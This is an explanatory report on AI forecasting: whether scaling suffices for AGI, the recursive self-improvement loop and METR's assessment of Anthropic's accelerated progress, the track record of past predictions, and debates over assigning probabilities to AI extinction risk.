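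These gains do not fully support either side. Much of the improvement came from scale, as the optimists expected, but recent progress in planning also relied heavily on applying reinforcement learning to language models, which some people would count as the missing insight. The experts were better at noticing what models lacked than at judging which gaps would need a new idea.

The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) surveyed 475 people, most of them academics, for its 2025 report on the future of AI research. About 76% thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. Their answers depend on what they counted as a current approach. Someone who expected two more advances as large as reasoning models could have answered "very unlikely" and still expected AGI within a few years.

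LeCun has made the best-known case for a different approach. His 2022 paper, *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*, proposes systems built around a world model, which predicts how a situation will change and how an action would affect it. The model would predict an abstract summary of the future and ignore unpredictable details, such as exactly how each leaf on a tree will move. LeCun left Meta at the end of 2025 to start a company based on this idea.

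He has also argued that models that produce one token at a time must fail on long answers because their mistakes accumulate. But this assumes that a model can't correct its mistakes, and reasoning models often do better when they write thousands of tokens, because they can check their work and start again. The case for world models doesn't depend on this argument, since video and physical experience contain information missing from text, and a robot has to predict the effects of its actions.

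Genewein and colleagues report a fairly broad consensus that today's training methods are insufficient for human-level AGI. The missing abilities they list include continual learning (a model keeps learning after its release), much longer working memory, and reliable decisions in changing environments. They describe work on these abilities as evolutions of the current paradigm, and many researchers are already doing it. They use "paradigm shift" only for more dramatic changes, such as completely new architectures or hardware that imitates neurons, and consider predicting these "near impossible". They expect such shifts mainly when the current approach reaches its limits.

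Their list of possible bottlenecks on the way from AGI to superintelligence is wider than a list of missing ideas.

| Bottleneck | How it could slow progress | What might relieve it |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Good training data run short | Synthetic data, simulations and learning from interaction |
| Resources | Money, chips or energy can't keep up | Revenue from AI and greater efficiency |
| Neural networks | Large pretrained networks can't reach AGI | New methods |
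| Harder research | The easy discoveries run out | AI that helps with research |
| Abstraction | Models trained on human concepts can't form their own | Learning from interaction, or many models working together |
| Evaluation | Nobody can grade superhuman work fast enough | AI that helps people with grading |
| Deliberate slowdown | Accidents, misuse or a public backlash lead to restrictions | Commercial and international competition |

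Genewein and colleagues do not say which of these will matter most. They leave open whether each one would stop progress for years or only slow it down.

Models have not clearly closed the gap in learning from little data. In *The sample efficiency black hole*, Patel (2026) argues that developers may have mostly given models more and better examples without making them much better at learning from each one. If so, models will keep struggling where examples are scarce. Developers may find a method that learns from far fewer examples, or they may collect or generate enough examples that they don't need one, as they have already done for much of mathematics and programming. A forecaster who correctly identifies the gap still has to guess which will happen first.

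## Does AI that does AI research make progress easier or harder to predict?

AI systems now do some of the research that might produce a new supply of examples or a way to learn from fewer of them. If better models speed up research, and faster research produces better models, progress can feed on itself, which AI researchers call recursive self-improvement. According to METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025), some economic models predict that this could produce in months what would take many years at the current rate. The effect could also fade if discoveries get harder faster than AI gets better at making them.

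### A loop with a threshold

In many models of the loop, the outcome depends on the return to research, r. Tom Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives a common way to estimate it:

r = growth rate of algorithmic efficiency / growth rate of research inputs

Algorithmic efficiency is how much a developer gets out of each unit of compute, and research inputs are the labour and compute used to improve it. If r is above 1, each doubling of research inputs more than doubles efficiency.

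Now suppose AI does all the research on a fixed number of chips. Doubling efficiency then lets the developer run twice as many AI researchers, but the next doubling takes more work.

- If r is 1.2, each doubling of efficiency takes 2^(1/1.2), or about 1.78, times as much research as the one before. Twice as many researchers finish it in 89% of the time.
- If r is 0.8, each doubling takes 2^(1/0.8), or about 2.38, times as much research. Twice as many researchers need 19% longer.

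If the first doubling takes a year, the next two go as follows.

| Doubling of efficiency | Time if r = 1.2 | Time if r = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| First | 12 months | 12 months |
| Second | 10.7 months | 14.3 months |
| Third | 9.5 months | 17 months |

After three doublings, the slower case (r = 0.8) is only 11 months behind the faster one (r = 1.2), so anyone watching the early doublings would need very good measurements to tell which case they were in. But the tenth doubling would take about four months in the faster case and almost five years in the slower one. In the slower case, efficiency keeps improving, but ever more slowly. In the faster case, the formula fits infinitely many doublings into about nine years, so something outside the model would have to stop them.

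Nobody outside the AI companies has such measurements. Epoch AI estimated that efficiency had grown between twofold and 50-fold a year. If research inputs tripled each year, r would be between 0.6 and 3.6.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

For most of 2026, the public evidence about AI that does AI research came largely from AI companies. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, for example, reported that the company's engineers were producing eight times as many lines of code a day as in earlier years, but warned that this almost certainly overstated the gain in productivity.

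METR then spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use, and interviewed about 15 employees. It published its assessment on 5 November 2026. The main measure was AECI, Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's capability index. METR compared growth in these scores since October 2025 with the earlier rate. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports the following results.

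| Estimate | Speed compared with the earlier rate |
|---|---|
| Main analysis of AECI | 1.9× (95% interval 1.5–2.8) |
| Other ways of analysing the scores | 1.1× to 2.9× |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4× |
| METR's overall judgement for well-specified tasks | about 2× (1.3× or 3× would not surprise it) |

On the main estimate, Anthropic made as much progress in one year as it had previously made in about two. The acceleration is harder to see in released models. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that people who looked only at released models could reasonably have seen a single jump, with no lasting change of pace. The lower figure for all developers may mean that Anthropic's earlier progress was unusually slow, which would make its recent pace look better by comparison. The index also covers mostly tasks with clear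 answers, and Anthropic's models are nearing the top scores on many of the tests.

Anthropic redacted key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts, saying it was removing "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR states that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that its own researchers and Anthropic's remained very uncertain about it. Full publication might not have resolved that uncertainty, but it would have let outsiders estimate r themselves.

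### What sped Anthropic up?

METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration, but it had no decisive evidence, and Anthropic's staff disagreed about AI's share, according to EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026). METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, though it thought other factors had probably contributed in late 2025. It also found that AI could not yet make major contributions by itself to the most important parts of training a model.

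If AI did cause most of the acceleration, it must have sped up Anthropic's researchers by much more than a factor of two. Ajeya Cotra (2026) works out how large the speedup would have to be in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. She is on METR's staff but did not work on the assessment.

1. Overall progress comes from better methods and more training compute. If compute grows no faster than before, methods must improve two to three times as fast to double the overall pace.
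2. Finding better methods takes both labour and compute for experiments. If the two matter equally, only the square root of a gain in labour shows up in the result, so researchers must work four to nine times as fast.
3. Faster progress uses up the easy discoveries sooner. After several months of it, the necessary speedup might be about tenfold.

Cotra points out that this is close to the twelvefold speedup that some Anthropic staff reported in informal polls. METR gave those polls little weight because people had answered without much thought. In an earlier METR trial, in early 2025, developers thought AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them about 20% slower.

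Thomas Kwa (2026), also of METR, had reached a lower figure in July from Anthropic's code statistics. He assumed that coding once took half of a researcher's time and that AI did not speed up the other half. Eight times the code would then make a researcher √8, or about 2.8, times as productive. He combined this with a formula from the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt:

research speed = labour^0.55 × compute^0.45

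With compute unchanged, a 2.8-fold gain in labour makes research 1.77 times as fast, and doubling its speed would take a 3.5-fold gain. Kwa wrote four months before Cotra and used different evidence, so their estimates don't contradict each other, but nobody can tell from public data which is more accurate.

Extra compute for experiments could explain some of the gap. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that a company whose researchers got faster would want to give them more compute to test their ideas, and that counting this compute cuts AI's share of the acceleration to less than half. Greenblatt's formula gives a roughly similar result. If labour and research compute grew by the same factor, labour would account for 55% of the gain, which would reduce METR's 80% to 44%. Tadepalli infers the extra compute from Anthropic's incentives, which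 are weaker evidence than its accounts would be. But whether the acceleration came from AI or from compute matters for forecasts, because a developer can keep multiplying its research compute only if it can buy the chips.

In November 2026, the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist proposed in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* that reinforcement learning, rather than the feedback loop, might explain Anthropic's acceleration. OpenAI's capability scores started to rise about twice as fast in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, and nobody credited coding agents for that. Anthropic's scores sped up by a similar factor in late 2025, perhaps because it got the same benefit from reinforcement learning a year later. This explanation fits the timing well, and it fits METR's view that factors other than AI contributed in late 2025. METR still thinks AI is responsible for most of the acceleration now,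 but its reasons are redacted.

dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's chart and found that a one-off jump with the first Mythos model, followed by growth 1.63 times as fast as before, also matched the scores quite well. On that reading there is still an acceleration, but a smaller one.

### Bottlenecks and replies

*Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (Naam, 2026), published five weeks before METR's assessment, argues that the loop is too weak to cause runaway progress. Naam accepts that AI helps to improve itself but calculates that the effect would have to be five to ten times stronger just to sustain itself. He argues that real research is harder than benchmarks, that ideas get harder to find, and that keeping up the pace takes exponentially more resources. Developers may therefore need better AI just to avoid slowing down. Naam adds that forecasters have repeatedly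 underestimated AI and that he could be making the same mistake.

He also saw no sign of runaway acceleration. METR's results weaken that point, since they include unreleased models. They weaken his main argument less, because research can speed up even when r is below 1. Research gets faster each time AI takes over another part of the work. Once AI does all of it, this source of acceleration is gone, and what happens next depends on the return to research.

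Compute for experiments may be the tightest bottleneck. O'Shei (2026), in *Research acceleration runs into physical compute limits*, points out that engineers with AI can write and debug a test in hours instead of days, but must still wait for cluster time, power and clean data to run it. Under Greenblatt's formula, if labour doubled while research compute stayed fixed, research would speed up by a factor of only 2^0.55, or about 1.46. For the loop to run away, r would then have to exceed 1.8 instead of 1. The threshold would be lower if more efficient methods also made experiments cheaper.

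Kwa replies that compute is growing too, and puts the rate at threefold a year. By the same formula, that would speed up research about 1.6-fold a year even if labour didn't improve. Revenue from better models also helps pay for more compute. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, calculates that the revenue of leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing at an annual rate of eightfold in early 2026. This eases the compute bottleneck for a year or two but doesn't remove it, because a leading developer can't increase its share of the world's chips forever.

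Another possible bottleneck is the work that coding tools don't do, such as choosing which experiment to run. Kwa argues that this was not a strict limit at Anthropic. Suppose researchers spent half their time coding, and every piece of code needed a fixed amount of other work. Even if coding became instantaneous, they could only double the time they spent on other work, so they could use at most twice as much code. Anthropic reported eight times as much. Some of that is padding, since developers in METR's trial wrote perhaps 1.8 times as many lines for comparable tasks when they used AI. Adjusting for this still leaves more than four times as much code, though some of it may have been barely useful.

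*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. But Anthropic redacted the details, so sceptics such as Naam cannot check whether METR considered the limits they worry about.

### Do scale-dependent methods weaken the loop?

Methods that help more at larger scale complicate estimates of r. Past developers found such methods and then trained ever larger models with them, so part of the measured gain came from the extra compute. If AI researchers had only a fixed number of chips, they would not get that part of the gain, and r would be lower than the historical record suggests.

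Davidson accepts this objection but thinks the effect is small. He illustrates it with a hypothetical developer that trains one model with 10²⁵ calculations in 2025 and another with three times as many in 2026.

1. The usual estimate asks how much compute the 2025 methods would have needed to match the 2026 model. If the answer is 10²⁶ calculations, the new methods are 3.3 times as efficient.
2. A fairer test for a world with fixed chips is to train with the 2026 methods at the 2025 scale. If the old methods would need 2.5 × 10²⁵ calculations to match that smaller model, the gain is only 2.5-fold.

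Davidson guesses that companies make such comparisons every few months. Compute grows little in that time, so its growth can't inflate the result much. It can inflate estimates far more when they span a decade, as with the 22,000-fold gain in language models.

Even a modest correction could matter if r is near the threshold. In Davidson's example, the correction cuts the yearly gain by about a quarter, from 1.74 doublings to 1.32. The same proportional cut would lower an r of 1.2 to 0.91, turning a runaway loop into one that slows down. His numbers are only illustrative, and the real correction could be larger or smaller, so a company would have to measure it before claiming to know which side of the threshold it is on.

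### What would narrow the range?

The loop makes long forecasts harder, because a small error in r grows with every round. Even over two years, the range is wide. Anthropic would make two years' worth of progress at its old pace if it fell back to that pace, four years' worth if it kept its present pace, and 12 if the pace doubled each year, to four and then eight times the old rate. Cotra's simplest extrapolation, in which the acceleration keeps compounding, leads to superintelligence within a year. According to Mowshowitz, Greenblatt had thought carefully about the question and expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 for 2026.

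The observations that would help most are fairly specific.

| Observation | What it would help to settle | Who can make it |
|---|---|---|
| New methods tested at the previous year's scale | How far extra compute has inflated r | AI developers |
| Compute spent on experiments each year | How much of the acceleration came from AI's labour | AI developers |
| How researchers divide their time, and how useful their extra code is | Whether work other than coding holds research back | AI developers |
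| Scores of the next few generations of models | Whether the pace keeps rising or has changed only once | Anyone for released models, developers for the rest |

The last of these will distinguish nostalgebraist's explanation from a compounding loop. If Anthropic benefited late from reinforcement learning, its progress should continue at its new, steady pace, while a strong loop should keep speeding it up. Outsiders may not see the difference for some time, because the strongest models are unreleased.

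Published summaries can also differ from a company's private estimates. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions of a risk report that Anthropic wrote in August. In the public version, Anthropic put the speedup from AI at "not yet" a factor of two. In the private version, which METR read, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two, called that more likely too high than too low, and added that the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR judged it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for this risk.

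Davidson wants the companies to publish the comparisons at equal compute. Mowshowitz supports the journalist Kelsey Piper's proposal that Congress subpoena Anthropic's evidence, which could let legislators see the figures without revealing them to the company's competitors.

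## How have past predictions of AI progress turned out?

People have been predicting human-level AI since 1950. In the best-known early mistakes, forecasters expected AI to advance far faster than it did. In the 2020s, they have more often underestimated its progress.

### Promises that came too early

In 1950 the mathematician Alan Turing proposed a test in which a judge talks to a hidden machine and tries to tell it from a person. He estimated that computers would pass 30% of the time by 2000, but they did not. In 1970 Life magazine quoted the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky as expecting, within three to eight years, a machine with the general intelligence of an average person that could read Shakespeare, grease a car and play office politics. Nobody had built such a machine by 1978. Minsky later said the magazine had misquoted him.

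Others at the time were more cautious. *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2019) describes a poll that the AI researcher Donald Michie took at a London lecture series in 1972. Most respondents thought human-level machine intelligence was at least 50 years away, which meant 2022 or later. Few people quote that forecast, but it has proved far more accurate than Minsky's.

*How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) examined the 95 predictions in a database of 257 that gave a date for human-level AI. The dates were often 50 years apart. Of the 62 predictions classed as expert, 21 put human-level AI 16 to 25 years away, as did 13 of the 33 classed as non-expert. A date in that range is close enough to make a forecaster's work seem important, but far enough away that the forecaster will probably retire before it can be proved wrong. The 15 predictions that had already failed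 followed a similar pattern.

The study became known for showing that experts' predictions looked just like everyone else's, but that result came from a spreadsheet error. AI Impacts' *Can AI researchers say anything useful about when strong AI will arrive?* explains that the column used to identify experts actually recorded how each prediction was justified. Ray Kurzweil and four others were counted as both experts and non-experts. When Armstrong regrouped the data, 54% of predictions by AGI researchers were for dates 10 to 25 years away, compared with 27% for other AI researchers and 13% for people who were neither researchers nor futurists. The samples are small, but they suggest that people who chose to work on AGI were especially optimistic about it.

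Armstrong and Sotala also separated progress that needs only hard work, which people predict fairly well, from progress that needs a new insight, which is hard to predict. Their example of the second kind was a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers. They took the conjecture's age as a hint that no proof was close, but a mathematician and an AI model found one 14 years later.

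### Limits that models have crossed

In March 2022 Gary Marcus published an essay titled *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall*. ChatGPT and the growth of METR's time horizons soon showed that the title was wrong as a forecast of the pace of progress. The essay's weaker claim, that scale alone might not be enough, has held up better, because much of the later progress came from reinforcement learning.

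Carlini asked sceptics to name in advance something that language models would never be able to do, and to admit they were wrong if models did it. Around 2021 he had been fairly certain that a model trained to predict the next word could not write more than a few coherent paragraphs. In March 2025 he listed four other limits that people might believe in.

| Proposed limit | Evidence against it |
|---|---|
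| Models can't learn from a few examples | OpenAI's o3 solved abstract puzzles from fewer than four examples each, at great expense |
| Models can't do better than their training data | Models trained on games by weak chess players played better than any of those games |
| Models can't reason beyond a fixed number of steps | Models can write out intermediate steps before they answer |
| Models can't produce new knowledge | AI proved open problems in mathematics in 2026 |

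Carlini already considered the first three partly wrong when he listed them. He thought the fourth might be the last barrier but was hard to define, because most new results apply old ideas to different problems.

The Riemann hypothesis is a demanding test of it. Mathematicians have a formula that estimates how many prime numbers lie below any given number. For one million, the formula gives about 78,628, which is about 130 more than the true count of 78,498. The hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859, implies that such errors always stay small, with a maximum of about 550 for one million.

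In October 2026 Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) reported that AI had proved a weaker version of the Riemann hypothesis and that human experts had worked through the argument. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of the full hypothesis that he had found with Claude. According to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), he released it as about 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every logical step. Two organisations that maintain Lean and its mathematical library endorsed the proof the next day. Alpöge's attempt at a version for people to read ran to more than 250,000 pages, and he called it an "unreadable travesty of slop" (Romero, *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*,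 2026).

A proof that mathematicians had sought for 167 years is new knowledge in any ordinary sense. Alpöge guided the search and credits Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument. One could therefore still claim that models need an expert's direction to make such discoveries, but that is a much weaker claim than the one on Carlini's list.

### What surveys of AI researchers measure

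*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart et al., 2024) surveyed 2,778 researchers in late 2023 about when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The combined forecast gave a 50% chance by 2047. That was 13 years earlier than the date from a similar survey in 2022, which had given 2060, almost the same as the 2061 forecast from 2016.

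ChatGPT was released between the last two surveys, so researchers had good reason to change their minds. But their answers also depended heavily on how the questions were worded.

| How the question was put | Date or delay for a 50% chance |
|---|---|
| "When will the chance reach 50%?" | 17 years |
| "What is the chance within 10, 20 or 50 years?" | 34 years |
| Machines can do every task (both versions combined) | 2047 |
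| Machines can do every occupation | 2116 |

The last two dates are 69 years apart, though they should be close together because an occupation is made up of tasks. Grace and colleagues could not explain the gap. People who were asked about occupations had first considered particular jobs, such as surgeon and truck driver, which may have made full automation seem harder.

The change in wording doesn't explain the shift from 2060 to 2047, because both surveys used the same methods. Even the longer of the two answers in 2023, 34 years, was shorter than the combined answer of 37 years in 2022. But the expected dates for 32 narrower tasks moved by an average of only one year, and 11 of them moved later. If researchers had worked out the date for human-level AI from the dates for particular abilities, the two should have moved by similar amounts, so the large shift looks more like a change in their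 general impression.

Researchers in the survey also thought it would take 27 years, until about 2050, for AI to solve a long-standing open problem in mathematics, such as the Riemann hypothesis or another Millennium Prize Problem. Alpöge and Claude solved such a problem three years after the survey.

### Forecasts one to three years ahead

Short-range forecasts are easier to score. In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament with 169 participants. Some were specialists in subjects such as AI and climate change, and others were superforecasters, people with excellent records in earlier forecasting contests. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers the first 38 of 172 questions with known answers. The table shows the probability each group gave to the actual outcome of four questions about AI.

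| Outcome | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU (general knowledge) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

Both groups underestimated AI progress, superforecasters more so. Both also greatly overestimated progress in green hydrogen and in removing carbon dioxide from the air, so they were not simply pessimistic about technology. Across all 38 questions, individual forecasters were no more accurate than a simple rule that extended the current trend. The rule had an advantage because many questions concerned things that change slowly.

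Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* gives the results of a later survey, which asked 421 people to predict AI's progress over 2025. Most of the respondents who worked in AI were early in their careers, and half of all respondents expected machines to outdo people at every task by 2030.

| Measure | When the survey opened | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
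| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (computer security) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the country's top problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

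These forecasts were much more accurate than the tournament's, perhaps because they covered only one year and came from people who followed AI closely. Most benchmark forecasts were close, but even this enthusiastic group predicted only about half of the companies' actual revenue. Respondents who expected human-level AI by 2030 were no more accurate than those who expected it later. Similarly, in the tournament, accuracy on the short-term questions had almost no correlation with beliefs about long-term risks. Accuracy over one year is therefore little reason to trust someone's long-range view.

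Ajeya Cotra came third among the 421, yet early in 2026 she wrote that she had underestimated AI again. In a survey that ran from 20 April to 11 May, experts predicted the length of the tasks that AI would be able to complete 80% of the time by the end of 2026. Their median was 3.4 hours, up from 1.5 hours when the survey opened. On 8 May METR reported 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). Before the survey closed, AI had already made most of the progress that experts expected for the whole year.

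### Would the Riemann proof count?

The same institute runs a panel of 339 experts, described in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025). In mid-2025 the institute asked them how likely AI was to "solve or substantially assist in solving" a Millennium Prize Problem by the end of 2040. The median answer was 60%, but a quarter of the experts gave more than 81% and another quarter gave less than 30%.

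It may seem that the optimists won in November 2026, but the question has detailed rules.

1. The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers $1 million for each problem, must credibly report that AI, or people who testify to substantial help from AI, have found a solution.
2. If people solved it with AI's help, a majority of five specialists must agree that AI's part was original and important, and that the solution probably could not have been produced without AI.
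3. If Clay makes no such report by the deadline, the answer is "No".

Dan Mayland, a superforecaster who helped write the panel's paper, took the first rule to mean that the Clay Mathematics Institute must formally accept the solution. The institute's *Millennium Prize Rules* require publication in a qualifying outlet, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, Mayland explains that a solution would therefore have to appear by the end of 2025 to count for 2027. He gave a 2% chance of that happening.

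Alpöge posted his proof on his own website as code, not a research paper. If Mayland's reading is right, the 2027 question will resolve as "No", even though the proof arrived 13 months before the deadline. The answer for 2030 will depend on whether a qualifying outlet publishes the proof by the end of 2028. Clay took about seven years to recognise the solution of the Poincaré conjecture, the only Millennium Prize Problem solved before the panel began. A similar delay would push this decision into the 2030s. But the panel's rule mentions only a credible report by Clay, which might come before the prize conditions are met.

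A common measure of forecast accuracy is the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, with "Yes" counted as 1 and "No" as 0. Lower scores are better.

| Forecast | Probability | Score if "Yes" | Score if "No" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median expert, 2030 | 20.4% | 0.63 | 0.04 |
| Mayland, 2030 | 40% | 0.36 | 0.16 |
| Expert at the lower quartile, 2040 | 30% | 0.49 | 0.09 |
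| Expert at the upper quartile, 2040 | 81% | 0.04 | 0.66 |

A journal's timetable could decide whether Mayland or the median expert gets the better score for 2030, though neither was trying to predict how fast journals work. Mayland's forecast was higher than most partly because Demis Hassabis said in early 2025 that Google DeepMind might be a year and a half from solving one of the problems. Applied to AI in general, Hassabis's estimate was only a few months too early, though a different company produced the proof.

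Even a clear "Yes" for 2040 would not show that the cautious experts were badly calibrated, because events with a 30% chance should happen three times in ten. A "Yes" would be 2.7 times as likely if the right probability were 81% as it would be if it were 30%, which is modest evidence from a single question. The speed of the proof is more informative, since the median expert gave only about a 20% chance of success by 2030 and mathematicians needed far less time.

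The Metaculus question *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem?* (2024) has different conditions. It requires an AI that operates independently and a proof in a peer-reviewed journal, and the Riemann proof meets neither condition. The median forecast, from just 17 forecasters, was December 2035.

### How AI 2027's authors changed their dates

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote a forecast called *What 2026 Looks Like*. It reads like a "somewhat garbled but basically reasonable history" of the four years after he wrote it, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*. Kokotajlo was later the lead author of *AI 2027*, a detailed story published in April 2025 in which AI takes over AI research and soon becomes superhuman. The favorable assessment of his earlier forecast comes from one of his co-authors on *AI 2027*.

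In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland, another co-author, says the story's timeline was similar to Kokotajlo's median when they began writing. He also points out that adding detail makes any scenario less likely to come true. If a story has ten independent details that are each 80% likely, the chance that all ten happen is about 11%. The authors' stated dates are therefore a better test of their forecasting than whether events follow the plot.

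Those dates have moved in both directions. By the end of 2025, Kokotajlo's median forecast for the arrival of an "automated coder" was late 2029. The term means AI so useful that a leading company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved his median to mid-2028. Lifland's moved from early 2032 to mid-2030, according to AI Productivity's *AI Timeline Forecasters Just Moved Their Predictions 1.5 Years Closer* (2026). The project's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved both forecasts slightly earlier again. News reports had made the earlier delay sound like a reversal, and Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) replied in *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* that their estimates had shifted gradually.

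The forecast changed in early 2026 because it added results for new models, switched to METR's revised tasks and estimated that time horizons were doubling faster than every 5.5 months. In a simplified calculation, an automated coder that is ten doublings away would take 55 months at 5.5 months per doubling, but 40 months at four. That 15-month difference is close to the actual change of about a year and a half.

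Kokotajlo and Lifland revised their forecasts in response to evidence about the speed of progress. They have much less evidence about how far AI still has to go. If the automated coder needed 15 doublings instead of ten, at one doubling every four months it would arrive 20 months later, and nobody can yet measure which number is right. The two forecasters use the same model and data, but their dates are still about two years apart, which is more than either of them changed his own forecast. Their revisions are a reason to trust their honesty, but not to treat their latest dates as precise.

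### How much trust has each kind of forecast earned?

Forecasters are well calibrated if the events they give an 80% chance happen about 80% of the time, and likewise for other probabilities. Checking this takes many results. If those events really happen 60% of the time, it would take about 16 independent questions to clearly distinguish the shortfall from bad luck. Questions about AI are rarely independent, because one unexpectedly good method can raise scores on many tests at once. The four misses in the 2022 tournament may therefore partly reflect the same mistake.

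No forecast of when AGI will arrive has yet proved correct. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a study for RAND, lists the lack of resolved forecasts among the field's main weaknesses. It finds that surveys, prediction markets and models based on compute have all moved towards earlier dates, and regards this agreement as a stronger signal than any one method. But the people behind these forecasts watch the same model releases and read one another's work, so the methods are less independent than they look. The range of plausible dates also remains wide. In spring 2026, experts on the institute's panel gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree AGI exists before 2100, with a median date of 2050 if it happens.

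Wording can distort even a carefully designed survey. According to a comment on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* (2025), the institute first reported that its average expert saw a 23% chance of "rapid" progress by 2030. It had actually asked experts what share of the panel would later choose "rapid" as the best description. An expert could expect 23% of colleagues to choose "rapid" and still be sure those colleagues would be wrong. The institute corrected the text after readers objected.

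The record best supports forecasts that extend a measured trend by about a year and allow for faster progress than expected. Forecasts of dates decades away have shifted too much with question wording and the prevailing mood to justify narrow ranges. This applies to late dates as well as early ones, since researchers expected progress in mathematics to take far longer than it did.

Claims that AI can never do something have a poor record, but that record is an unfair test. A claim with no deadline can be proved wrong on any day but never confirmed, and limits that still hold are rarely reported. Sceptics could be tested more fairly if they named a task and a date. Carlini built a simple application for recording such predictions and checking them later, but he reports no scores from it in his essay. His own wide forecast is also hard to score, because he did not state a probability for either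 extreme, so neither outcome could prove him wrong.

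## What does the uncertainty imply for confident predictions of utopia, catastrophe or stagnation?

Some critics of AI forecasting would prefer everyone to leave out probabilities, as Carlini did for his extreme scenarios, because they think a number for something like human extinction is a guess that looks like a measurement. Others reply that anyone who makes plans already relies on such numbers.

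### Can anyone give a probability?

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (AI as Normal Technology) that a forecaster can justify a probability to a sceptic in only three ways, and that none of them works for extinction caused by AI.

- Induction means counting similar past events, as insurers do with car accidents. Nothing in the past resembles losing control of a superintelligent machine.
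- Deduction means calculating from a model. Astronomers can estimate the risk from large asteroids because they have seen thousands of small impacts and know the physics. Nobody has a comparable model of how technology and governments will develop.
- Judgment means trusting a forecaster's record, but nobody has a record of predicting extinctions.

Estimates of extinction risk from AI vary widely. In the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, the median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the middle half of the experts ranged from 0.25% to 12%. The median superforecaster gave 0.38%. The participants spent months trying to persuade one another, but few changed their minds.

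Narayanan and Kapoor also show why more scoring would not help. They imagine two forecasters who both know the true probability of every event. One reports it exactly, and the other never reports less than 1%, even for a one-in-a-million risk. If the two answer different questions, it would take about a hundred million forecasts to be 95% sure that the better one would get the better logarithmic score. With Brier scores, it would take about a trillion. If they answer the same questions, a rough calculation still gives about 100,000.

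This argument applies only to very small probabilities. We can still check whether a forecaster who gives a 60% chance to an AI development next year is better than one who gives it 10%, and Narayanan and Kapoor accept forecasts of that kind. They agreed with a 96% forecast on Metaculus that machines would match human intelligence before 2040. But the question counted doing well in graduate exams as matching human intelligence, and they considered that test too weak to matter for policy.

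The blogger Scott Alexander argues in Astral Codex Ten's *In Continued Defense Of Non-Frequentist Probabilities* that a probability describes the balance between outcomes, not how much anyone knows. The chance of heads is 50% both for a fair coin and for one that may be biased in an unknown direction. He thinks a forecaster who says "20%" about AI is only being clearer than one who says "unlikely", and that people who want to know how much evidence supports the number can ask.

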